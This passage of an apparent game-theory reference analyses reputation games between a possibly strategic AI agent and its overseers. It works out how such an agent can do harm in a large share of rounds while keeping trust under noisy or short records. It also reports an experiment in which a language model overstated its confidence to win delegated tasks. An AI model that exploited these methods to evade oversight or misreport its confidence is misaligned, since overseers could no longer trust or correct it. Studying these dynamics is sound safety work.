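A warehouse record usually shows incidents, which can happen to a careful robot too. Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem to such records in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992). The counting argument still works, but we have to count evidence instead of rounds. Olivier Gossner found a short way to do this in 2011, which *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) restates using the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

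While the agent acts like the commitment type, the logarithm of its reputation rises each round, on average, by the divergence between the outcomes it produces and the outcomes overseers expected. The logarithm starts at log r, where r is the agent's initial reputation, and cannot go above 0, so the expected total of these divergences over all rounds is at most −log r. For an initial reputation of 0.01, this bound is 4.6.

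In the slow-evidence example, the incident rate is 10% after safe conduct and 20% after harmful conduct. An overseer who withholds trust thinks harm is at least as likely as not, so she expects an incident with probability at least 15%. If the agent is safe, the true probability is 10%, and the divergence is at least 0.0109 in each such round. Because the total divergence is limited to 4.6, there can be only about 420 of these rounds on average. If harmful conduct led to incidents 70% of the time, the limit would be about 20 rounds.

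Noise therefore makes a reputation much slower to build, so the agent needs more patience. With the slow-evidence rates and γ = 0.99, the guarantee is only 0.03, which is useless because the agent can get 1 by always choosing harm. With γ = 0.9999, the guarantee is 1.92. The agent also needs the game to last. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that when an action can end play permanently, the game may end before overseers stop being surprised.

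### How much harm a good reputation allows

None of this guarantees safe conduct. As Wolitzky notes, the theorem implies only that the agent earns about as much as it would by always taking its Stackelberg action, not that it always takes that action.

An overseer trusts the agent as long as she thinks it is at least slightly more likely to act safely than to do harm. An agent could therefore do harm in almost half of all rounds without losing her trust, for an average payoff of nearly 2.5. Her average payoff would be about 1.5, half of what she gets from a safe agent. If overseers think the agent might be a commitment type that mixes safe and harmful actions in this proportion, a patient strategic agent can secure an average payoff of almost 2.5.

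Even when the only commitment type is always safe, an average payoff of 2 is compatible with harm in two-thirds of rounds. The agent would get that payoff if overseers trusted it in two-thirds of rounds and it did harm in half of those and in every round when they were watching. The payoff bound alone permits this, though the other equilibrium conditions may rule some of it out.

The theorem also guarantees little about what overseers believe. A long safe record convinces them that the agent will keep acting safely, but they may not learn its type, as with the robots that differed only on overloaded shelves.

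### Why the reputation runs out

Cripps and colleagues show that when the record is noisy, the imitation cannot last. They make three assumptions about the game.

The first assumption is *full support*. Like the common support assumed for passive learning, it means that no single outcome can rule out either kind of conduct. The second is *identification*, the counterpart of identifiability in Doob's theorem. It means that the two kinds of conduct produce different distributions of outcomes, whatever the overseer does. The third is that the commitment isn't credible. The overseer has exactly one best reply to the commitment type's conduct, but that conduct and that reply are not an equilibrium of a single round. In the table above, the overseer's best reply to safe conduct is trust, but the agent's best reply to trust is harm.

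Under these assumptions, if the agent is strategic, its reputation almost surely falls to 0 in every Nash equilibrium. The proof runs by contradiction:

1. The agent's reputation is a bounded martingale from the overseers' point of view, so it settles down to some value.
2. Suppose it settles above 0 although the agent is strategic. The overseers must then have stopped learning from outcomes, which by identification means that they expect a strategic agent to behave just like the commitment type.
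3. Since they expect safe conduct from either type, they trust.
4. The agent can read the same record and work out that they will go on trusting for a long time, almost whatever happens next. Its best reply is to do harm.
5. The overseers can foresee this, so they cannot expect safe conduct from a strategic agent after all.

The agent has to lapse at least occasionally, for a similar reason. If overseers were certain that a strategic agent would be safe today, they would learn nothing about its type from today's outcome. In the simplest equilibria, where behaviour depends only on the current reputation, tomorrow would then be the same whether or not an incident occurred today. The agent would therefore gain nothing from being safe today, so it would not be safe.

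A single lapse barely damages an agent's reputation when overseers expect lapses to be rare. Suppose the agent's reputation is 0.50 and overseers expect a strategic agent to lapse in one round in a hundred. With the slow-evidence rates, they then expect incidents in 10.1% of rounds from a strategic agent and 10% from a commitment type. An incident lowers the reputation only to 0.4975, because they attribute it to bad luck. A lapse raises the probability of an incident by ten percentage points, so it lowers the expected reputation by less than 0.0003, while the agent gains 1 immediately. If the overseers had expected a strategic agent to do harm in every round, the same incident would have cut its reputation to 0.33.

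The lapses add up, but very slowly. If an agent lapsed in one round in a hundred, it would take more than 400,000 rounds, on average, for the odds that it is a commitment type to fall to a tenth of their starting value. By then it would have done harm about 4,000 times. If it lapsed in one round in ten, the same drop would take about 4,300 rounds.

A more patient overseer would also eventually learn that a strategic agent is strategic. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows this for a single overseer who stays for the whole game, cares about the future, and has private information that prevents the agent from working out exactly what she believes. The paper also shows that there is a limit, across all equilibria, to how slowly reputations disappear, so the agent cannot put off discovery indefinitely by steering play towards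 an equilibrium that suits it better.

The exceptions occur when the third assumption fails. If the agent preferred to be safe when overseers trusted it, it could keep a reputation for safety forever, and overseers would have no reason to object. A harmful exception is a commitment type that does harm exactly half the time. Overseers are then indifferent between trusting and overseeing, so they can vary their response to make the agent willing to imitate this type forever. They may never learn which type they have, and half of all rounds are harmful.

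### What overseers do with the truth

Once overseers are sure that the agent is strategic, they can predict what it will do, but this doesn't give them a way to stop it. Cripps and colleagues prove that play then approaches an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows the agent's type from the start. In one such equilibrium, the single-round outcome repeats forever, so the agent always does harm and every overseer watches it closely. Each overseer earns 1, compared with 3 for an overseer who trusted a safe agent.

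The paper shows that this ending can occur under one further technical condition. For any starting reputation and any level of patience, there is an equilibrium in which a strategic agent and its overseers eventually settle into harm and oversight with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If the agent is patient, this comes after a long period in which the overseers trust it because of its reputation. As the paper remarks, overseers would therefore care about their place in the sequence, and the earlier places are better.

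This outcome is not always the only equilibrium. Suppose that harmful conduct leads to incidents 70% of the time, safe conduct leads to them 10% of the time, and the agent is very patient. There are then other equilibria, in which overseers reward a clean record even though they know the agent is strategic.

| Conduct once the type is known | Harmful rounds | Agent's average | Overseers' average |
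|---|---|---|---|
| Constant harm, constant oversight | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Agent tosses a coin each round; overseers always trust after a clean round, and one time in six after an incident | 50% | 1.83 | 1.5 |
| Agent is safe and trusted until an incident, followed by three rounds of harm and oversight | 23% | 1.77 | 2.54 |

Cripps and colleagues describe the coin-tossing equilibrium. The probation scheme in the last row is an illustration made for this reference. It works because an agent that did harm while overseers trusted it would gain 1 but bring on the next probation sooner. Its overseers have the same true belief about the agent as those in the first row, but harm is less than a quarter as common. The difference comes from how each overseer expects the agent to respond to the record.

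These better endings are possible only if outcomes are informative about the agent's conduct. Overseers have to penalise incidents to make safe conduct worthwhile, but a safe agent sometimes has incidents too. With the slow-evidence rates, harm raises the probability of an incident by only 0.1, so the penalty for each incident must be at least 10 to offset the gain of 1 from harm. A safe agent has an incident in one round in ten, so these penalties would reduce its average payoff per round from 2 to at most 1, which it could earn without being trusted.

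Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, gives a general limit on what an agent can earn when everyone knows its type. If a round is clean with probability c after safe conduct and d after harmful conduct, the limit is the larger of 1 and 2 − (1 − c)/(c − d). With the slow-evidence rates, both values equal 1. If overseers ever trusted the agent, it could earn more than 1 by always doing harm, so in equilibrium they never trust it. Once the agent's reputation is gone, the only possible ending is therefore constant harm under constant oversight.

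In the slow-evidence case, a small doubt about the agent's type therefore greatly increases a strategic agent's payoff. With γ = 0.9999, a 1% chance of being the commitment type guarantees it an average of at least 1.92, compared with 1 without the doubt. The overseers also benefit in the rounds when they trust the agent, because they trust it only when they expect at least 1.5, which is more than they will get after learning the truth.

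### When every lapse shows

If the record shows the agent's conduct exactly, a strategic agent can imitate a safe one forever. Suppose every overseer trusts the agent until its first harmful act and never again afterward. Being safe earns the agent 2 in every round. A single harmful act earns it 3 once and then 1 in every later round, which is no better if γ is at least one half. An even moderately patient strategic agent is therefore always safe.

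The agent's reputation never changes in this equilibrium, because overseers expect both types to act safely. If it starts at 0.01, then after ten thousand safe rounds they still think there is a 99% chance that the agent is strategic. These overseers, who see an exact record, never learn the agent's type, yet it never does any harm. Learning the type is therefore not necessary for safety. It is not sufficient either, since overseers with a noisy record learn the type and may still suffer harm.

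An exact record can preserve a strategic agent's reputation because a single lapse would prove that the agent is strategic. In a noisy record no single outcome is conclusive, so the agent risks almost nothing with its first lapse. An exact record does not guarantee safety, though, because other equilibria exist in which the agent does harm. It also fails to preserve the reputation if the commitment type mixes safe and harmful conduct, with a bias towards safety. A harmful act is then only weak evidence that the agent is strategic, so a first lapse again carries little risk, as in a noisy record.

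### Patience and time

A patient agent can thus be sure of a high average payoff even though its reputation will certainly disappear. The two results are compatible because Levine and Fudenberg fix the initial reputation and then make the agent patient enough, while Cripps and colleagues fix the agent's patience and then let the interaction continue. As the reputation falls, the guarantee requires more patience, until it requires more than the agent has.

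For example, with γ = 0.999 and the slow-evidence rates, a reputation of 0.01 guarantees the agent an average payoff of 1.31 from then on. Once its reputation falls below about 1 in 1,900, the guarantee drops below 1 and no longer matters.

By then the agent may have little left to lose. With γ = 0.999, all rounds after round 5,000 together make up less than 1% of its average payoff as calculated at the start. The agent can therefore have a high average payoff even if overseers eventually never trust it. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2015) describes the payoff bound as real at the outset but irrelevant in the long run when monitoring is imperfect. The overseer in round 10,000 still bears all of that round's harm, even though the round barely affects the agent's average.

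### Agents that might have been replaced

Reputations do seem to last in long-running relationships, and Cripps and colleagues take their result to mean that something must keep renewing the doubt about types. Replacing the agent might do this, as when a supplier updates a robot's software without telling anyone. An overseer reading a bad record then can't be sure it belongs to the current agent.

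*Impermanent types and permanent reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) studies a long-lived agent that may be randomly replaced at any time without the overseers seeing it. The paper finds a lower bound on the agent's payoff that holds at the start and after any history that can occur. In Wolitzky's summary, if the agent's type is randomly redrawn with a small probability ρ in each round, the agent is always at least as well placed as a new agent with a reputation of ρ × r, where r is the original reputation. The product ρ × r may be tiny, but the guarantee depends on its logarithm.

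Suppose the agent is replaced at random once every million rounds on average, and each new agent has a 1% chance of being the commitment type. With γ = 0.9999 and the slow-evidence rates, the guarantee is roughly 1.7 after any history, compared with 1.92 at the start without replacements. Even rare, unseen replacements are therefore enough to keep good conduct worth something to the agent throughout the game.

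Because the agent's type can change, overseers can never be permanently sure of it. The agent still does less harm than if it misbehaved constantly, because it can earn 1.7 only if overseers often trust it, and they won't do that unless it is often safe. The passive learner considered earlier drew the wrong lesson from changing types because it assumed the type was fixed. Here the overseers know that the type can change, so even an agent with a bad record has a reason to behave well.

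### If distrust hides the agent's conduct

The guarantees so far require overseers to see outcomes even when they withhold trust. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result must be modified when the players move in turn, because different strategies of the agent may then look the same to the overseer. If she blocks the agent before it acts, she is never surprised, so the agent's reputation never doubles and she may distrust it forever.

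Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, analyses a game with this structure in which no type of agent is incorruptible. A buyer decides whether to trust a seller. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does, the seller can make an effort or cheat her. Every type of seller gains by cheating, but the gain differs by type, and only the seller knows its own type. In the worst equilibrium, even a very patient seller gets 0, so Pei works out the best one.

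In the equilibria Pei constructs to reach that best payoff, buyers trust the seller at first and slowly learn about its type from its actions. A seller that has damaged its reputation by cheating can rebuild it with effort. Eventually the buyers stop learning. A very patient seller does better in these equilibria than if the buyers knew its type, unless its temptation to cheat is the weakest they think possible.

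Pei also works out how often the seller cheats. Let g be the buyer's gain from honest effort and l her loss from cheating. For every type except those with the weakest and the strongest temptation, the share of trusted rounds in which a very patient seller cheats comes close to g/(g + l), which is also the formula for the oversight threshold q* when oversight is free. With the warehouse payoffs, such an agent would do harm in about 34% of the rounds in which the operator trusted it, leaving her no better off than if she had never let it act.

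## Can learning reward the wrong behaviour?

In the reputation games so far, the agent benefits from doing harm, and the overseers' attention to its record temporarily deters it. Learning can also cause the harm. Even if an agent wants exactly what the overseers want, knowing that they are reading its record may lead it to avoid an action they need, so that they don't mistake it for a worse agent that would have done the same thing.

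### The mechanic

The standard example is from *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003). Motorists arrive one at a time, and each decides whether to hire the same mechanic. If a motorist doesn't hire him, both get 0. If she does, he learns whether her car needs a tune-up or a new engine, which are equally likely, and then chooses which of the two repairs to do. She gets u from the right repair and −w from the wrong one, where w is larger than u. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs he did but not whether they were right.

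Suppose that u is 100, w is 200 and the mechanic has a 1% chance of being bad. If nobody were watching, a good mechanic would always make the right repair, and hiring the mechanic would be worth 98.5 on average. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, explains why this outcome fails when later motorists are watching.

1. An honest mechanic replaces the engine in half of all cars, and a bad one in every car. Each replacement therefore doubles the odds that he is bad, while a single tune-up proves that he is good.
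2. If motorists expect a good mechanic to be honest, they hire him as long as the probability that he is bad is at most 2/3. Seven replacements in a row raise it from 1% to 56%, and an eighth raises it to 72%, after which nobody hires him again.
3. Suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, all of them worn out, and the next car needs an engine too. Replacing it earns him 100 now and nothing afterwards. A tune-up loses him 200 now but clears his name, which is worth 100 on every later visit. He prefers the tune-up if his discount factor γ is above (u + w)/(2u + w), or 0.75.
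4. The motorist who arrives after seven replacements can foresee this. A good mechanic will give her a tune-up whatever her car needs, and a bad one will give her an engine. She expects to lose 50 either way, so she stays away.
5. Nobody now hires him after seven replacements, so the sixth leaves him one engine from ruin, and the motorist who comes next stays away as well. The argument works back to the first motorist, who is 99% sure that the mechanic is good and still doesn't hire him.

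A good mechanic can't solve this problem by compromising. To be worth hiring, he has to make the right repair on at least two-thirds of cars, so he can replace the engine in at most five cars out of six. Each replacement still multiplies the odds that he is bad by at least 1.2. If motorists ever hired him, there would be a highest level of suspicion at which they would do so, and just below that level he would refuse to replace an engine.

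This version assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption, they may hire him occasionally, but Ely and Välimäki prove that his average payoff still falls towards 0 as he becomes more patient. Patience helped the agent in the standard reputation games, but here it makes him more willing to sacrifice today's customer. If motorists were certain of his type, there would be an equilibrium with honest repairs on every visit.

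A coding agent could be in the same position. If bad agents always propose rewriting a module, a good agent might patch a module that does need rewriting instead of rewriting it, to avoid looking like them.

### When a good record requires bad conduct

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identify the conditions under which other games have this problem. Overseers must be able to stay away, and staying away must hide what the agent would have done. Every action that would persuade them to take part must have some chance of looking like a bad agent's work. The agent must also have another action that makes this misreading less likely, as the unneeded tune-up does. Staying away must also be the worst thing the overseers can do to the agent. If these conditions hold and agents that stay honest regardless of incentives are rare enough, a very patient agent can earn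 little more than it would if nobody ever took part.

An overseer who can block any proposal meets the condition that participation is optional, but Tong's game doesn't, because her overseer can't prevent the agent from playing.

If motorists could see whether each car worked afterwards, they could solve the problem by rewarding correct repairs, provided the mechanic's diagnosis were always right. Ely and colleagues show that the problem returns if the diagnosis is occasionally wrong. If it is wrong 5% of the time, an honest mechanic replaces an engine and gets a working car on 47.5% of visits, while one who always replaces engines does so on 50%. Even a successful replacement is therefore slight evidence against him, raising the odds that he is bad by about 5%. With evidence this weak, it would take a very long run of replacements to drive motorists away, so the theorem matters only for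 an extremely patient mechanic.

Trade can survive under some conditions. With the payoffs above, motorists hire him regardless if there is more than a one-in-three chance that he is honest by nature. A smaller chance may not be enough. If honest-by-nature and bad mechanics are both very rare, the honest ones must be vastly more common than the bad ones for trade to survive. A good mechanic could also prove himself by paying each customer enough (a little over 50 here) that she would come even if he then did the same repair on every car. The problem doesn't arise if customers can see exactly what rule he follows, including what he does with each diagnosis.

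Some field evidence suggests that customers reward the wrong behaviour. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* finds that motorists in California were 30% more likely to return to a vehicle emission inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. An inspector who wants repeat business therefore has a reason to pass a car that should fail. Customers' response to the record pushes him away from the correct decision, as it does the mechanic, although he is trying to please customers rather than prove his honesty.

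### Overseers who look ahead

Ely and Välimäki also show that the loss is avoidable when everyone has long-run goals. Suppose a single motorist keeps coming back, with γ = 0.9. She can hire the mechanic once, expecting to lose 50, and watch what he does. A good mechanic will do a tune-up to clear his name, and she can then expect 100 on every later visit. At 99% confidence, those visits are worth 0.99 × 100 × 9 = 891, far more than the 50 she expects to lose. A motorist who comes only once would bear the loss and leave the benefit to others. The test works only if a bad mechanic can't resist replacing the engine.

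Looking ahead is not always enough. *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting* (Deb, Mitchell and Pai, 2022) studies an overseer and an agent who both stay for the whole game. In each round, the overseer decides whether to pay for a trial. The agent controls what happens in the trial and only wants the trials to continue. A good agent sometimes has a sound idea and sometimes a risky one, while a bad agent has only worthless ones. Only a good agent can produce a success, so one success proves that the agent is good.

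Suppose the overseer gains 1 from a success and loses 3 from a failure, and each trial takes 0.02 from her payoff. In each round, a good agent has a 20% chance of a sound idea, which always succeeds, and a 30% chance of a risky one, which succeeds one time in ten. If she knew that the agent was good, it would have no reason to run the risky ideas, and she could gain 0.18 per round on average. But an agent on its last chance will run them, because only a success can save it. Even if the agent is almost certainly good, this trial loses her about 0.60 immediately, on average. The trial has a 23% chance of success, which would gain her another 1.62 in later rounds when γ = 0.9, so her overall expected loss is about 0.23.

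The overseer might promise more chances to an agent that holds back its risky ideas. Deb and colleagues prove that this fails in any equilibrium where an agent that proves itself good gets some further trials. If she keeps seeing no success, she must eventually reach a last chance. She won't grant it, because the agent would gamble on a risky idea, so the chance before it becomes the last. The same reasoning rules out every earlier chance, so she never runs a trial, even if she is 99% sure that the agent is good.

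Paying the agent a bonus for success makes the gamble more attractive. Agreeing to stop after a fixed number of rounds, whatever happens, can help. The agent then gains nothing by proving itself, so it has no reason to gamble. In this example, an overseer who starts at 99% could offer up to 31 trials on those terms, but she would have to drop the agent at the end even if it had succeeded many times. Greater patience would also solve her problem, because with γ above about 0.935 she would gain from a trial even if the agent gambled.

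*Bad reputation due to incompetent expert (2025)* reports another breakdown with a long-lived customer, in a market where some recommenders lack expertise and worry about their reputation. Far-sighted overseers can therefore avoid the mechanic's problem but not every problem of this kind.

### A bad name that becomes deserved

When an overseer blocks an agent whose type never changes, her belief about the agent stops changing and may stay wrong. If the agent instead responds to incentives, her distrust can become correct.

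*The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) models an agent that decides each round whether to make an effort, which costs it c, while an overseer decides whether to use the agent. The agent earns 1 whenever it is used. The overseer gains from using an agent that makes an effort and loses from using one that doesn't. If she uses the agent, the next overseer learns whether it made an effort. If she doesn't, the next overseer learns this only with a small probability π. Some agents always make an effort and some never do, but the paper focuses on those that respond to incentives. A new agent, usually of the same type, occasionally replaces the old one, and the overseers don't see the change.

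Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of staying for another round, effort reduces its payoff by 0.5 per round, and π is 5%. An agent with a good reputation nets 0.5 per round and would lose that reputation if it stopped making an effort, so it continues. An agent with a bad reputation would lose 0.5 per round while nobody used it, with only a 31% chance that an overseer would notice its effort before the agent left. It therefore makes no effort, and the overseers are right to avoid it.

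In general, if δ is the probability that an agent stays for another round, the agent maintains a good reputation when c is below δ. It tries to repair a bad one only when c is below δπ/(1 − δ + δπ), the probability that someone notices its effort before it leaves. Between these cutoffs (0.31 and 0.90 in the example), two identical agents can behave in opposite ways because of something a predecessor did long ago. Levine proves that this is the only equilibrium in part of that range (c above about 0.49 in the example), provided that types change rarely enough and overseers don't coordinate on a date for a fresh start.

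Occasional checks on a distrusted agent can therefore give it a reason to try, as well as informing the overseer. If overseers noticed the agent's effort in just over 11% of the rounds in which they didn't use it, an agent with a bad reputation would start trying to repair it. The trap also disappears if the agent can see whether the overseer is using it before it decides how hard to try. An ordinary agent would then make an effort whenever she used it, so she could safely try using it.

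### The Confidence Game

An overseer who can't learn enough from outcomes might ask the agent how confident it is. Reputation can make this kind of evidence unreliable too. Wolitzky describes a model by Stephen Morris in which an adviser who shares the listener's goals avoids advice that a biased adviser would give. If both kinds of adviser care much more about the future than the present, their advice conveys no information.

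Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, apply this kind of reasoning to an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The user, who acts as the overseer, can also do the task herself, which takes more effort but always works. She is myopic and doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how capable it is.

In each round, the agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it. More able agents get easy tasks more often. The agent then reports high or low confidence. An honest agent tells the truth, while a strategic one says whatever earns it the most fees over time. The user delegates if she thinks success is likely enough. If she doesn't delegate, she doesn't see whether the agent would have succeeded. She then updates her beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability.

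The game has two rounds, and honest reporting by a strategic agent is not an equilibrium in either. In the last round, the agent has no reason to protect its reputation, so if high reports win the fee, it will report high regardless of the task.

If the user expects every agent to report honestly in the first round, she takes a high report to mean that the task is easy. If the agent fails, she puts it down to bad luck, since agents sometimes fail at easy tasks. Because she trusts the report, an agent with a hard task can claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose nothing if it fails. The proof for this round assumes that the players don't settle on a final round that is worse for both of them than another available one. Without this assumption, honest reporting can be sustained only where it doesn't affect the agent's pay.

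### Bluffing and hiding

How much the agent exaggerates depends on what a failure would do to its reputation. Suppose a user delegates only after a high report. If she would still trust the agent after a failure, it always bluffs on hard tasks. If one failure would lose her trust, bluffing earns a fee now but puts the next one at risk. An impatient agent still always bluffs, while a more patient one bluffs some of the time. If a hard task has a 15% chance of success, an agent is impatient enough to always bluff when it puts more than 46% of the weight on the current fee. Some agents are trusted so little that they lose the user's trust after one delegated task, even if it succeeds. They always bluff if the current fee matters more to them than the next one, and only sometimes otherwise.

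Among patient agents, greater trust leads to more bluffing. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy whatever the agent's ability, that agents succeed at 90% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, and that the user delegates when she thinks success is at least 60% likely. The agent puts 30% of the weight on the current fee.

| User's probability that the agent is honest | Hard tasks a strategic agent overstates | Hard tasks overstated across all agents |
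|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 10% |

The more the overseer trusts the agent to be honest, the more readily she blames a failure on luck, which lets a strategic agent get away with more. When she puts the probability of honesty at 0.9, a strategic agent seems so unlikely that a failure doesn't change her decision.

Making the agent more patient wouldn't reduce the bluffing in the first two rows. It would only make her forgive failures more often. With a 30% weight on the current fee, she gives the agent another chance after about half of its failures.

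An agent can also hide an easy task by reporting low confidence. This makes sense only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks, so strategic agents can give low reports this meaning only if the user puts the probability of honesty below one half. Even then, the agent also overstates its confidence on some hard tasks.

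### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the strategic agent in the first round. They told it the true probability that it would succeed, so any false report had to come from the incentives, not from a poor estimate of its own ability. The user was a formula that updated by Bayes' rule. They tested 25 combinations of beliefs about honesty and ability, each at four levels of patience.

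The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It also reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks, so almost all of its misreporting overstated its confidence. In 36 of the 100 settings, the user would have refused regardless of the report, so the average includes cases where the model had, in theory, no reason to prefer either report.

Theory predicts bluffing on every hard task, but the model bluffed on about 72% of them. The researchers also had it estimate its earnings from each report, and its choices matched these estimates 95% of the time. But the estimates were too low. When the user was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average, and when its next fee was guaranteed, it estimated less than half the amount. It bluffed less than the theory predicts because it underestimated how easily the user could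 be fooled.

In another test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and judged its own chances of being right. It was already overconfident when asked directly, averaging 82% confidence but 73% accuracy. The game widened that gap from about 10 to 19 percentage points. Its reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the difference in average confidence between the two fell from 29 percentage points to 14. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% in it.

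The researchers estimated the damage by combining the model's reporting in the first experiment with the calculated behaviour of a user who takes reports at face value. This user loses 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew how the agent reports could recover 29% of that loss by choosing better. The remaining 71% comes from lost information, because the agent gives high reports for both easy and hard tasks, and even a sceptical user can't tell which is which. This share rises with users' trust in the agent, from 59% when the probability of honesty is 0.1 to 95% when it is 0.9. If every agent is strategic and fewer than 64% are able, a user who believes the reports would be better off without an agent.

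### From two rounds to many

Arghal and colleagues defend the two-round game by treating the second round as a stand-in for all later rounds. In any round, an agent has to weigh the current fee against the reputation that will earn it future fees. This defence is reasonable for the basic temptation to bluff, which doesn't depend on how many rounds remain, because an agent loses nothing by bluffing if failure never counts against it.

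But in a game with no fixed end, users can also put the agent on probation, suspending it after a failure even if they believe it was honest. Suppose everyone knows that the agent is strategic, the tasks are those in the table's example, and γ = 0.99. Users delegate after every high report, but refuse for three rounds after each failure. A suspension costs the agent about 1.3 fees, and a bluff on a hard task has an 85% chance of causing a suspension. The expected loss of about 1.1 fees is slightly more than the fee the agent would gain by bluffing, so it reports honestly. Users are willing to refuse during a suspension because they expect the reports to be uninformative then, and a task chosen without information succeeds only 52.5% of the time.

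Honest reporting is therefore possible in indefinite play, though it requires suspensions in about 13% of rounds. This doesn't work in the two-round game, because nobody can threaten a suspension after the last round. Arghal and colleagues also consider only strategies that depend on the past through the user's current beliefs. That rules out suspensions, which punish the agent even though those beliefs haven't changed. Their theorem still shows that a user can't keep a strategic agent honest merely by forming accurate beliefs about it.

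The experiment also leaves the effects of repetition open, because the model made only first-round choices. It had been given the rules of the game and faced a simulated user, and the only real tasks were mathematics questions. The 56% measures how it responded to the game's incentives, and there is little reason to expect the same rate from an assistant in ordinary use. The model also had no long history of play from which to correct its view of the user. The theory suggests that it would have bluffed more if it had learned how readily she delegated and how easily its reputation survived.

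## What if each overseer sees only part of the record?

Each overseer in the reputation games could read the agent's whole record, so she began with everything her predecessors had learned. Real overseers often have less information. An operator starting a shift may have only last week's log, a summary score, or the knowledge that the previous operator let the robot run. The agent may also be able to delete log entries or return under a new name.

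### Why beliefs stop settling down

If each overseer sees everything her predecessor saw plus one more outcome, their beliefs form a martingale and therefore converge. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) derives this from the fact that the available information only grows. Doob's theorem and the proof that a strategic agent eventually loses its reputation also depend on this growth, and Tong's proof requires keeping a running total of the evidence without ever resetting it.

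Suppose instead that each overseer in the slow-evidence example sees only the last five rounds. She starts from the usual prior of 0.30, and the agent repeats its action whatever she chooses.

| Incidents in the last five rounds | Her belief | Her choice | Share of rounds, harmful agent | Share of rounds, safe agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | Trust | 33% | 59% |
| One | 0.35 | Trust | 41% | 33% |
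| Two or more | 0.55 or more | Stop | 26% | 8% |

However long a harmful agent has been running, its overseer wants to stop it in only 26% of rounds.

Her belief is no longer a martingale, because she can predict which way it will move. If the only incident she can see is in the oldest of the five rounds, her belief is 0.35. Tomorrow that incident drops out of view, so her successor's belief will be 0.19 unless a new incident occurs, which she thinks has a 13.5% chance. She therefore expects her successor's belief to be 0.21, and her successor will probably trust the agent more simply because the log is short.

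Overseers who see a longer log are more likely to want to stop the harmful agent: 87% of the time with 100 rounds, and almost always with 1,000. But for any fixed log length, a few overseers will keep making the wrong choice, however long the interaction continues.

### Safe conduct under short memories

The argument that overseers can be surprised only a limited number of times also fails here, because an overseer who thinks better of the agent after seeing unexpectedly safe conduct can't pass that opinion on to later overseers. But Pei (2024) proves in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* that a patient agent can still secure the benefit of a good reputation, even if each overseer sees only the previous round.

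The result requires that each overseer see exactly how many safe and harmful acts the agent committed in the last K rounds, but not their order, and that she not know how long the agent has been running. There must also be some chance that the agent is a commitment type that always acts safely. Finally, a strategic agent must give up less by acting safely when the overseer trusts it than when she doesn't.

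The last condition is central to the proof. An agent with a clean recent record never gains by lapsing and later cleaning its record. It would clean its record only to win back trust, and acting safely reduces its payoff more while overseers distrust it. If that larger loss is worth accepting to regain trust, the smaller loss from staying safe was worth accepting to keep it. A strategic agent therefore lapses from a clean record at most once in the game. If the game ends after each round with probability 1 − γ, and r is the agent's initial reputation, an overseer who sees a clean record puts the chance of a lapse today at no more than (1 − γ)(1 − r)/r. For r = 0.01 and γ = 0.9999, that is about 1%, so she trusts the agent.

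Longer memories can make overseers worse off because, although more overseers can punish a harmful act, each has less reason to. Suppose an overseer trusts the agent when she thinks safe conduct is more than 70% likely. If each overseer sees the last four rounds, the agent can cause harm in every fourth round and still be trusted. Each overseer sees one harmful act and knows that the agent is strategic, but she puts the chance of harm today at only one in four. If she saw only three rounds, harm in every third round would be too frequent for her to trust the agent. Pei proves that with any memory shorter than four rounds in this example, a patient agent acts safely in almost every round of every equilibrium.

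The condition about costs is doubtful for oversight, because a robot that cuts corners probably gains most when nobody is watching closely. In the earlier reputation game, harm earned the agent 1 more whether or not anyone was watching closely, so the theorem doesn't quite cover that game. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) studies an agent that is more tempted to misbehave when others trust it. People who can still see a lapse know that the agent is opportunistic, yet they gradually trust it again. The losses fall on successors whose records no longer show the lapse.

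### Copying earlier overseers

An overseer may know what her predecessors chose without knowing what they saw. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that rational people in this position can end up copying their predecessors and ignoring their own evidence. Economists call this an *informational cascade*.

Suppose a different operator supervises the warehouse robot each day and can block it. She knows whether earlier operators trusted or blocked the robot, but not what happened on the floor. Before deciding, she runs a private test that is right 70% of the time. The prior is still 0.30 and the threshold 0.34.

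| Earlier choices | Belief before her test | After a "safe" result | After a "harmful" result | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.50 | Follows her test |
| One trust | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.30 | Trusts either way |
| One block | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Follows her test |
| Two blocks | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.84 | Blocks either way |

If the robot is harmful but the first operator's test wrongly shows it is safe, she trusts it, and the second operator can infer that test result from her choice. Even if the second operator's own test shows harm, the two results cancel out and leave her estimate at 0.30, so she trusts the robot too. She would have trusted it whatever her test showed, so the third operator learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. Every later operator trusts the robot, although 70% of their tests show harm.

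If the first operator blocks the robot and the second trusts it, the beliefs return to 0.30 and the process starts again. The operators end up trusting 38% of harmful robots forever (0.30/(1 − 0.70 × 0.30)). If they had pooled 100 test results, they would almost never have made this mistake.
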